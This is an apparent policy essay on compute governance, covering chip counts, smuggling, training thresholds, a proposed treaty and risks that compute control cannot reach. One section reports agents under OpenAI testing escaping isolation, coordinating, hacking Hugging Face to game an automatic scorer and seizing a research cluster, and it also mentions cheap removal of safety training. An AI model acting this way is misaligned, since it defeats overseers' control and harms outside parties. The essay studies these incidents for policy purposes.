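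This dependence also limits distillation. Somebody has to train the teacher model first, and its owner can restrict access to it. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that its findings are less alarming if distillation explains them, since cheap models could then appear only after an expensive one. Ho and his co-authors excluded distilled models from their main estimate in 2025, but the MIRI author included them because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. Including them seems right for forecasting how capabilities will spread under present conditions, but it would overstate the rate if leading developers guarded their models closely.

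Reusing existing models weakens the link further. A developer can fine-tune someone else's model, reuse some of its components, or enlarge it and continue training. *Beyond Training* lists all three among the ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. Whether they evade the threshold depends on how the law counts operations. Evasion gets harder as the count includes more of a model's history, but a developer building on someone else's model may not know how much compute went into it.

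### DeepSeek as a test case

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 from a few months before. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips. Many commentators concluded that American export controls had failed.

Much of the excitement was about a cost of $5.6 million. This was DeepSeek's estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. It left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's technical report states that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

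6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen threefold each year, in line with the older trend, it would have fallen almost sevenfold in that time. DeepSeek's efficiency was therefore close to the trend. But V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so the true rate was probably higher than threefold a year.

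Later releases support both sides of the argument about access and performance. In September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, only slightly more than V3. It scored 65.9 on the index used in the MIRI post, where GPT-4 scores 21.5. Grok 4 had reached the same level less than three months earlier with about 130 times as much compute. That comparison exaggerates the progress in methods, because xAI had spent heavily on compute, but it shows that this spending gave xAI only a short lead.

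DeepSeek still found that it needed more compute. It wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model lagged behind leading closed models in world knowledge because it had used less training compute, and that the company planned to increase pre-training. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. If so, some of R1's apparent efficiency came from compute that OpenAI had paid for.

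The MIRI author used V3.2-Exp as the baseline for a forecast that others could check: by 29 September 2026, some model would score 65 after training with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of what V3.2-Exp used. The critic who had called the method unreliable predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. Even the critic thus expected the compute needed for a given score to fall much faster than threefold a year, but thought such scores overstate real progress because developers train for the benchmarks and newer models use more inference.

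### Are compute thresholds still useful?

V3 was also well below every general threshold in law, including the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, had warned of this kind of problem in 2024. According to *Beyond Training*, she called compute thresholds shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability. New methods keep changing that relationship, and developers can add capability at inference, after training compute has been counted. She also argued that more training compute does not always mean more risk, since risk depends partly on how people use a model.

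Defenders of thresholds accept much of this, but reply that a threshold is only a first filter and that capability tests, the main alternative, also have faults. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that these tests need a finished model and that their results vary with the prompts and methods used. Failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that it is absent, and a developer could even train a model to do badly on the tests that decide whether the law applies.

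Treating the threshold as a filter answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, but leaves open where to set the threshold. Suppose a legislature chose 10^26 operations in 2023. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 by 2026 to keep marking the same capability. But it would have to rise to about 10^28 to keep pace with frontier training runs that grow fivefold a year.

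Lowering the threshold covers many more developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts over 200 models above 10^23 operations, compared with two in 2017. Raising the threshold exempts models whose abilities caused concern only a few years earlier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 operations, which makes sense if the aim is to examine only the newest models.

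Legislators could instead define the threshold in effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic progress much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The threshold might then be 10^25 operations "at 2023 efficiency". But there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. Estimates of progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year, so the adjustment after two years could be from 9-fold to 3,600-fold. The European Union has a more practical safeguard, which lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

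The defence of thresholds as a filter does not apply to plans that use them as a ban. Barnett examines a proposed treaty under which states would forbid training above a certain amount of compute and monitor all large clusters. As training methods improved, the states would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. He thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

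The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Barnett expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. These limits would target work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes training easier to spread across small sites. Officials might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but this is feasible only while few people can advance the frontier. Restricting ideas would mean restricting people, as it did with cryptography in the 1970s. Researchers could move to countries outside the treaty, and states might refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems learned to do the research, interviews with human researchers would reveal much less.

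## What happens once the chips are installed around the world?

The treaty that Barnett examines would have to cover the installed base, meaning the AI chips that companies and governments already own. A rule on production or sales affects only new chips. To control existing chips, officials have to find out who has them, and then need the owners' cooperation or the power to compel it.

### How many chips there are

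According to Epoch AI, the main manufacturers sold AI chips equal to more than 10 million H100s in 2025, bringing their cumulative sales to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, so it estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025. The other 4 million or so had been sold but were not yet running. For comparison, three of the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents combined.

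By two rough estimates, global AI computing capacity could reach 45 million or 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The lower estimate assumes that annual sales of computing power grow about 2.5-fold, the recent yearly growth rate of quarterly sales, to about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The higher one assumes that total capacity grows 2.6-fold over 2026, as it did in the year to mid-2026. Growth used to be faster. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

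Satariano and colleagues gave a much lower figure of 20 million chips for August 2026. They may have counted physical chips, and one newer chip can equal two or more H100s. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s. All these totals are uncertain. In most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

### Where they are and who owns them

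About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is still growing, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The rest of the world has the remaining 18 per cent or so, which would be about 8 million of the total 45 million H100-equivalents.

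The Chinese figure is the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using data on individual computing clusters, treated their numbers for China as lower bounds because little information about Chinese facilities is public. A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from these companies and other cloud providers. A government could therefore influence both developers through the few companies that rent compute to them.

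The share of chips in large data centres is harder to estimate. The 96 sites Epoch AI was tracking in November 2026 averaged about 165,000 H100-equivalents each and held roughly two-fifths of the world total. The rest could be in unmapped large sites or in thousands of small ones. Barnett writes that the "vast majority" of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. That may be true, given how much computing power five companies own, but the mapped sites hold too little of the total to confirm it.

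### Why rules on new chips take years to work

AI chips probably stay in service for three to six years, although the figure is disputed. Owners usually retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. They can then sell the old chips to buyers with smaller budgets. A secret project might keep old chips running longer than a business would, since it has fewer alternatives and may care less about its power bill.

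Suppose that from 1 January 2027 every new AI chip has to carry a tracking device, and nobody can add one to a chip already sold. The number of chips in service then changes each year as follows:

chips at year-end = chips a year earlier + new chips − retired chips

The table starts with 45 million H100-equivalents and, for simplicity, excludes chip retirements. In the first case, sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from 25 million in 2026, while in the second they stay at 25 million a year.

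| End of year | Untracked chips (millions of H100-equivalents) | Tracked chips if sales grow 2.5-fold | Untracked share | Tracked chips if sales stay flat | Untracked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 45 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2027 | 45 | 63 | 42% | 25 | 64% |
| 2028 | 45 | 219 | 17% | 50 | 47% |

When the total number of chips grows fast, the old chips soon become a small share of it, but their number does not fall until owners retire them. If chips last three years, those sold before 2026 would be gone by the end of 2028, and 25 million untracked H100-equivalents would remain. If they last six years, some chips sold in 2026 would still be running in 2032.

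Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A government that wants to know who has the most computing power can largely ignore the old chips after two or three years, but one that wants to stop anyone from training above a fixed limit cannot. One per cent of 45 million H100-equivalents is 450,000. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 7,900 chip-years, as calculated earlier, so that is enough for 57 such runs a year.

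If governments restricted chip production while introducing tracking, new chips would sell more slowly, and older, untracked chips would make up a larger share of the total for years. An update might add software-based tracking to some of the older chips, but only if their owners installed it.

The policy researcher David Manheim has argued that chip-production policy matters less than people suppose. The arithmetic supports him over a year or two. If every factory stopped making AI chips at the end of 2026, the chips already sold could still perform about 5,700 training runs of 10^26 operations a year, assuming nobody used them for anything else. His argument is weaker over a longer period because, in the growth case above, 83 per cent of the computing power at the end of 2028 comes from chips made after 2026. Whoever controls production in 2027 and 2028 can therefore influence most of that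 computing power.

### How many chips have escaped export controls

Sellers have already diverted some chips to China despite the American restrictions, putting them outside official control. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. China's total would then be about 2 million, or 10 per cent of world sales to that date, and customs and production data suggest a similar share.

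The range is wide because nobody can observe the trade directly. Epoch AI's researchers looked at both chips leaving legal channels and chips being resold in China. The same chip can appear in both kinds of evidence, so adding the two would count it twice.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. H100 servers typically list for about $35,000 per chip, so $3.2 billion would buy about 90,000 H100s, or about a seventh of the median estimate. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, because customs offices in two countries often classify or value the same goods differently.

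An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, put smuggled chips at between 1 and 40 per cent of China's training compute, with a median of 10 per cent (CNAS 2025). CNAS argued that smuggling was likely because similar goods had been smuggled before and because American chips were better, more plentiful and easier to program than the legal alternatives. These are good reasons to expect smuggling, but they don't show how much occurs. To estimate the scale, CNAS relied on six news outlets, whose separate reports added up to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024, and on online advertisements for restricted chips.

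CNAS also gave a lower median, 6 per cent, for another measure of China's compute. These figures may differ from Epoch AI's one-third partly because CNAS published in June 2025, while Epoch AI counted chips up to the end of that year. In late 2023, CNAS had judged the volume to be fairly low and expected it to rise, and Epoch AI thinks events have confirmed this.

Epoch AI's range is only 1.5 to 8 per cent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But even 290,000 H100-equivalents could perform 37 training runs a year of 10^26 operations each if one developer had them all, though in practice they are split among many buyers. Developers have trained single models across many small sites, but so far only models well below the frontier.

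### What Barnett's regime requires

Barnett bases his analysis on a treaty drafted by researchers at MIRI, where he works. He asks whether governments that came to see frontier AI as unacceptably dangerous could still restrain it. His answer assumes a demanding set of measures. States would ban large training runs, restrict research, and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. Devices on or near the chips would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. Factories would send new chips only to monitored sites, and each state would let the others verify all this.

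People could go on using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. He applies that term to any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help develop another that could, or be modified to do either. The aim is to prevent anyone from training such a model, because controlling its use afterwards would require monitoring even small clusters.

A state has little reason to hold back if its rivals carry on, so the regime has to be international. Each government then has to find the chips on its territory and also convince other governments that it has found them all. A state that had registered every chip would still have to prove that its military bases held no others.

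### Fifteen ways to lose control

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make such a regime much harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips become impossible to track | With difficulty |
| Hardware | New chip production becomes impossible to track | With difficulty |
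| Hardware | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips | Yes |
| Training threshold | Training spreads over many small sites | With difficulty |
| Training threshold | Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible |
| Training threshold | New kinds of AI or heavier inference make the threshold less relevant | Almost impossible |
| Training threshold | Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
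| Dangerous models | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Its weights get out | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A model that can run and copy itself without people gets out | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI or strongly supports it | With difficulty |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
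| Politics | States refuse international verification | Yes |
| Politics | States do not punish violations | Yes |
| Politics | AI development spreads to more countries, or the great powers fall out | With difficulty |

Three of the four reversible developments are political, and leaders can change their minds. Barnett cites the START inspections as a precedent, since Washington and Moscow accepted them despite deep distrust. The fourth, the failure of chip monitoring, is reversible because states could use cruder methods instead. They could open all computing work to inspection or, as a last resort, disconnect the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Disconnecting them would also end the economic benefits of running existing models.

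The nearly irreversible developments all concern knowledge or software. Governments cannot make researchers forget a better training method, and they have no reliable way to prove that someone has deleted a model. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. If a dangerous model could spread by itself, the remedies would be extreme. Barnett mentions a RAND report that considered high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded.

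Barnett thinks that governments could recover existing chips concentrated in hidden facilities if they had enough political support, but that the loss might be permanent if the chips had spread among a very large number of owners.

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some look optimistic given Barnett's own account of how the developments affect each other. When states refuse inspections, existing chips become harder to track, and untracked chips give other states more reason to distrust inspections. A refusal may be reversible in principle, but Barnett also thinks it could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model, which would be irreversible. A government would have to persuade the other side before that happened.

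Nobody knows when any of these developments would pass the point of no return. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, and says his recommendations would cost relatively little. He suggests, for instance, that they limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent compute in the cloud, which would keep chips in fewer places. But a hospital or university that has to rent may pay more and have less privacy, and Barnett does not estimate either effect. Uncertainty about the deadline is also a reason to act early at any date, so it does not help a government decide how much to spend now.

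### New chips and old chips

Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. A new manufacturing method that didn't need a giant factory would change this, but new methods have historically taken decades to mature.

Chips already in use don't pass through a bottleneck as new ones do. Smuggled chips may have left no records for investigators to follow. Some states would refuse to join an international register, and others might not want to include chips in military data centres. States that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and the stockpile would keep its value if the ban also stopped factories from making better chips.

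The diversion estimates complicate this comparison, because every smuggled chip was once a new chip from a well-known factory. A government that tracks production can learn how many chips exist, but not where they are after two or three resales. In fairness to Barnett, the export controls of 2022 to 2025 were not a tracking system, and the smuggling of several hundred thousand chips under weak rules doesn't show how many would be smuggled under strict ones. In 2025, CNAS recommended that BIS require sellers to notify it of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would be a first step towards a tracking system.

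### How well the assumptions hold

People who are less worried about installed chips can point to how concentrated their ownership is. The five largest owners are gaining share, and all of them are American companies that a government can regulate. Outsiders can also find large sites in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. On this view, governments can already locate most of the compute that matters, and the scattered remainder is too small to produce a leading model.

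This is a good answer for governments that want to oversee the frontier. Barnett says his measures are less useful to a government that will accept much lower assurance, such as one that relies on legal liability or company reports. But he is concerned with the absolute number of chips, which he notes is growing quickly in smaller countries. If the five companies kept their 71 per cent share, everyone else would own 13 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

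His regime also assumes that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. That range is reasonable for a frontier model but too high for models slightly behind the frontier. About 1,050 H100s could have performed the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 in three months. A monitoring system that covered only clusters of 10,000 chips or more would have missed that run, and as compute requirements fall, clusters of about 1,000 chips will be able to train stronger models.

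The claim about running models is right for a single copy. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight chips each can hold one copy. But one copy may not do much harm. Barnett is particularly worried about models that automate AI research, and a developer who wanted the output of thousands of researchers would need many servers. Large clusters would then matter for using such a model as well as training it, and a government could watch them.

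Better hardware is weakening that defence. After the eightfold gain in running agents from the H200 to the GB300, Nvidia's next generation, the Vera Rubin VR200, should bring a further gain of about 2.2 times, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. A project of fixed size therefore needs fewer chips with each generation.

The assumption that existing models are safe to leave in use is the most likely to fail. Under Barnett's definition, a model counts as dangerous if someone could modify it to make it dangerous, and nobody can rule that out for a model whose weights are already public. Better fine-tuning methods might give it abilities that its developer never found. If existing models are dangerous, governments would have to track almost every chip. A government that traced 99.9 per cent of 45 million H100-equivalents would still miss 45,000, enough to hold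 about 2,800 copies of a one-terabyte model.

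## Which AI risks lie outside the reach of compute control?

Compute control can reduce a risk only if causing the harm takes a lot of computing power and a government is able and willing to deny access to that power. Both conditions hold when a hostile state wants to train a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues think compute governance is best suited to dangers from a few general models that take enormous amounts of compute to train. Many other risks need little compute, because the harmful model is small or somebody has already trained it. Some risks do involve a lot of compute, but the companies that own it bought it legally and no government intends to cut them off.

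### Biological design models

Biological design models work with DNA, proteins or other molecules instead of text. Researchers use them to develop drugs, but the models could also help someone design a toxin or a pathogen. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that sixteen genomes designed with the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 had become working viruses that killed the bacterium E. coli, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out that viruses of this kind infect bacteria, not people.

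Biological models can take very little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a two-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. Executive Order 14110 therefore set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

A single server with eight H100s can reach this threshold in about a year, and the 20,000-chip cluster would reach it in three and a half hours. No inspector could find a run this small from satellite images or electricity bills, so the rule depended on developers reporting their own runs.

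The lower threshold would still not have covered AlphaFold 2. Lowering it further would have covered much harmless research, a drawback that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. The definition also left gaps. According to Hindustan Times, a fairly small model fine-tuned on genomic or structural data can design new viruses or toxins. Structural data describe a molecule's shape, so a developer could have argued that a model trained on them was not trained on "sequence data". The European, Californian and New York thresholds apply only to general-purpose models, so none of them replaces the revoked rule.

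Compute thresholds do more to address the biological risks of general-purpose models, which fall under the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' methods and formats differ so much that officials have trouble comparing the results.

Someone with a design for a biological weapon still has to obtain the genetic material and work with it in a laboratory, so policies on biological risk go well beyond the AI model. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers biological data, biological AI tools, DNA order screening and laboratory regulation. The United States has also imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

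A RAND report from August 2026 proposes nine biosecurity measures that support each other. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the report's reasoning that restrictions on materials and information may stop an individual with few resources, but that a state can get around them and has to be deterred. The report also recommends a central system for sharing warnings, because someone who spreads questions and orders among several AI models and DNA suppliers may look harmless at each one.

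### Weights that have already spread

A model's safeguards are easy to remove once its weights are public. Researchers spent $200 and used a single GPU to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which then answered the great majority of harmful requests. Monitoring every large computing cluster in the world would not have detected this.

Stolen weights spread just as easily. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours:

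(10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ (10^9 bits per second) = 8,000 seconds

Barnett thinks the authorities might stop stolen weights from spreading further if the thief had shared them with only a few people, but could hardly verify that no other copies existed. Locking the weights inside secure hardware may not prevent theft, because an attacker can sometimes extract data from a chip's physical behaviour. Barnett adds that a developer could take its own model out of such hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

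Chip controls limit what some thieves can do with a stolen model. A state that wants to offer the model to millions of users, or train it further, needs many chips and gains less from the theft if it cannot buy them. The controls hardly affect a criminal group that only wants to run a few copies.

A government can restrict a model directly while it is still on its developer's servers. Pandey (2026), in *Rogue AI Agent Escaped Its Test and Hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI Reveals*, reports that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, and placed similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such restrictions work because the company decides who can use the model, so they would not work on weights that people had already downloaded.

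### Lawful models and everyday harms

Some dangerous users need neither chips nor stolen weights. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 found that militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They used them for propaganda and for designing explosive devices. A few conversations use negligible compute, so the companies behind these tools instead block suspicious questions, monitor accounts and vet people who ask for more advanced capabilities.

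Other harms depend on how an organisation uses a model. An employer can discriminate against job applicants with a statistical model small enough for a laptop, and a regulator cannot judge whether the model is fair from the number of operations used to train it. Surveillance can take more computing, for example when a state analyses millions of video streams, so chip controls may make it more expensive, but they cannot set rules on who may watch whom. Job losses follow from employers' decisions to use legal products. A government could slow these losses by rationing compute for inference, but that would also hold back every useful application.

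Courts can deal with some of these harms directly. Kentucky is suing Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over harm to children. The complaint cites the suicides of a 13-year-old and a 14-year-old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. Its case concerns the product's design and what the company told parents, neither of which depends on the size of the training run.

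Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. They note that governments have preferred taxes, fines and penalties for most other harms. Money cannot undo a death caused by a chatbot, but restricting chips would be a very indirect way to make one chatbot safer.

### The breach of Hugging Face

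In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited weaknesses in its internal systems to exchange messages and reach the internet.

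Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had sent some 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

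OpenAI held its compute lawfully, so export controls and a chip registry would have made no difference. A low enough cap on training compute would have prevented the main model, but it would also have ruled out GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale. Older models may also be capable of such attacks. TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said its agents had already achieved similar results without the latest models. His company works on such agents, and he gave no details that others could check.

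Compute reporting could have helped most before the tests began. In May and June, OpenAI started training several new research models that it did not plan to release. If the law had required advance notice of training runs above a compute threshold, and these runs exceeded it, a regulator could have asked how OpenAI would isolate the models during testing.

Compute totals would have revealed very little once the test was running. If each of the 1,200 agents had its own server with eight H100s, they would have used 9,600 chips, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2. The real number was probably lower, because one copy of a model usually serves many agents. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products offer, but a meter would only have shown the company using as much compute as it had chosen to use. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent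 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working on OpenAI's premises for six days to understand what the agents had done.

Software that monitors the agents' written reasoning would have been more useful. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate favours the monitors, because OpenAI improved them after studying this incident.

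OpenAI's staff also had warnings that they did not act on. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

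An operator that controls the chips can stop agents once it knows what they are doing. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, but by then the agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described this as losing control of "a big chunk" of the company's computing infrastructure. OpenAI mentions only one cluster in its account, but even that shows an off-switch is less reliable if the agents can take over the system that operates it.

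Anthropic had similar failures. After reviewing 141,006 test sessions, it disclosed in July that its models had broken into three companies' systems because a mistake had given them internet access. It had overlooked some sessions, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*. In September, OpenAI reported six more incidents under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

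A developer can report an incident only after noticing it, but the report can lead to penalties. *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that California and other states have sued OpenAI for allegedly testing dangerous models without proper oversight. A government could add pressure by letting developers operate large clusters only if they isolate and monitor their agents, but it would first have to decide what proper isolation requires.

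### Can data centres limit misuse?

Defenders of compute governance can reply that large-scale misuse, like large-scale research, takes chips. If someone rents chips to run thousands of fraudulent agents, the provider can identify the customer and end the service. Barnett describes two stricter methods: searching for forbidden kinds of work and letting chips run only approved models.

There is a good case for governing inference, the running of trained models, when the target is a large operation on a commercial service. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to do this and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But these tools depend on a cooperative provider and a user of limited skill, and none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Even a cooperative provider has difficulty detecting misuse, because customers send huge numbers of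 small requests, often automatically, and a criminal can spread requests across many accounts. Reading every request would also invade privacy far more than recording a few large training runs.

Small models need no data centre at all. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10^10 operations for each token it writes. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, one H100 could therefore produce:

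(10^15 × 0.4) ÷ (1.6 × 10^10) = 25,000 tokens per second

A single chip could generate about two million fraudulent messages of 1,000 tokens each in a day. Text generation is often less efficient than this estimate assumes, but even at a tenth of the speed the chip could write more than 200,000. Other harms need only a few good outputs. Predicting a protein's structure, for instance, takes a handful of runs.

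Attackers can also steal computing power. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). Home computers have too little memory for the largest models, so hijacked data-centre servers are a more realistic way to run them. A chip registry would still list those servers under their lawful owners.

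| Risk | What compute control contributes | What must do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile state or reckless company trains a frontier model | Can deny chips and reveal large training runs | Capability tests and safety rules |
| Specialised biological models | Very little; a low threshold relies on self-reporting and misses the smallest models | Screening of DNA orders, control of sensitive data, laboratory regulation |
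| Published weights | Oversight before release; some limits on large-scale use afterwards | Testing before publication, stronger defences against attacks |
| Stolen weights | Limits what a thief without many chips can do | Security at the developer |
| Misuse of a developer's service | Lets providers cut off large users | Blocking of dangerous requests, account monitoring, vetted access |
| Discrimination and harm to users | Almost nothing | Anti-discrimination and consumer law, lawsuits |
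| Surveillance | Can raise the cost of the largest systems | Privacy law and limits on state power |
| Job loss | Can slow AI use only in general | Employment, training and tax policy |
| A laboratory's own agents attack outside systems | Advance notice of large models; a way to stop the agents if the operator still controls the chips | Isolation, monitoring of agents, incident reporting, liability |
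| Attackers run AI on hijacked computers | Almost nothing | Network security and rapid repair of software flaws |

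## Could rules on AI chips spread to ordinary computing?

When dangerous models need too few chips to fall under the rules, a government can accept the loss of control or extend the rules to smaller machines. Critics of compute governance expect scope creep, in which governments gradually extend controls meant for a few large data centres to small companies, home computers and research.

### From large clusters to home computers

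The argument starts from a fixed safety goal, such as preventing anyone from training a model above a certain level of capability. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach that level, so the government has to lower its limit on training runs. Smaller clusters can then break the limit, and officials have to monitor those too. Eventually a home computer is enough to train such a model. The government must then monitor consumer hardware, stop the research that makes training more efficient, or give up the goal.

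None of this applies to a government that only wants to oversee the most advanced developers, because it can raise its compute threshold as their training runs grow.

A strict limit could start low, as in the treaty that Barnett analyses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

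The proposal sets the threshold at 16 H100 chips because of how long a cluster that size would take to reach its two limits on computation. Using faster, less precise arithmetic at half its theoretical speed, the cluster would perform 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years for 10^24. According to the proposal, the threshold might have to fall to eight chips. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the cluster size that gives the same protection falls below a single H100 in about two and a half years, or in about 14 months if the cut is tenfold.

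A lower limit on chips is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think officials could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". The scope-creep argument gives a reason to expect pressure for wider controls, but a government that adopted them might be unable to enforce them.

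A limit can also reach more people without anyone changing it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed training threshold will capture more models each year, and that the yearly increase will grow. Cheaper hardware similarly brings more people under limits on clusters. If a dollar keeps buying 1.5 times as much performance each year, a cluster equal to 16 H100s will cost about $66,000 after five years.

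CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that American export limits written for AI chips had begun to cover a few CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary computers and servers. CSET expects the limits to cover a larger share of CPUs because chip designers are improving them for AI calculations.

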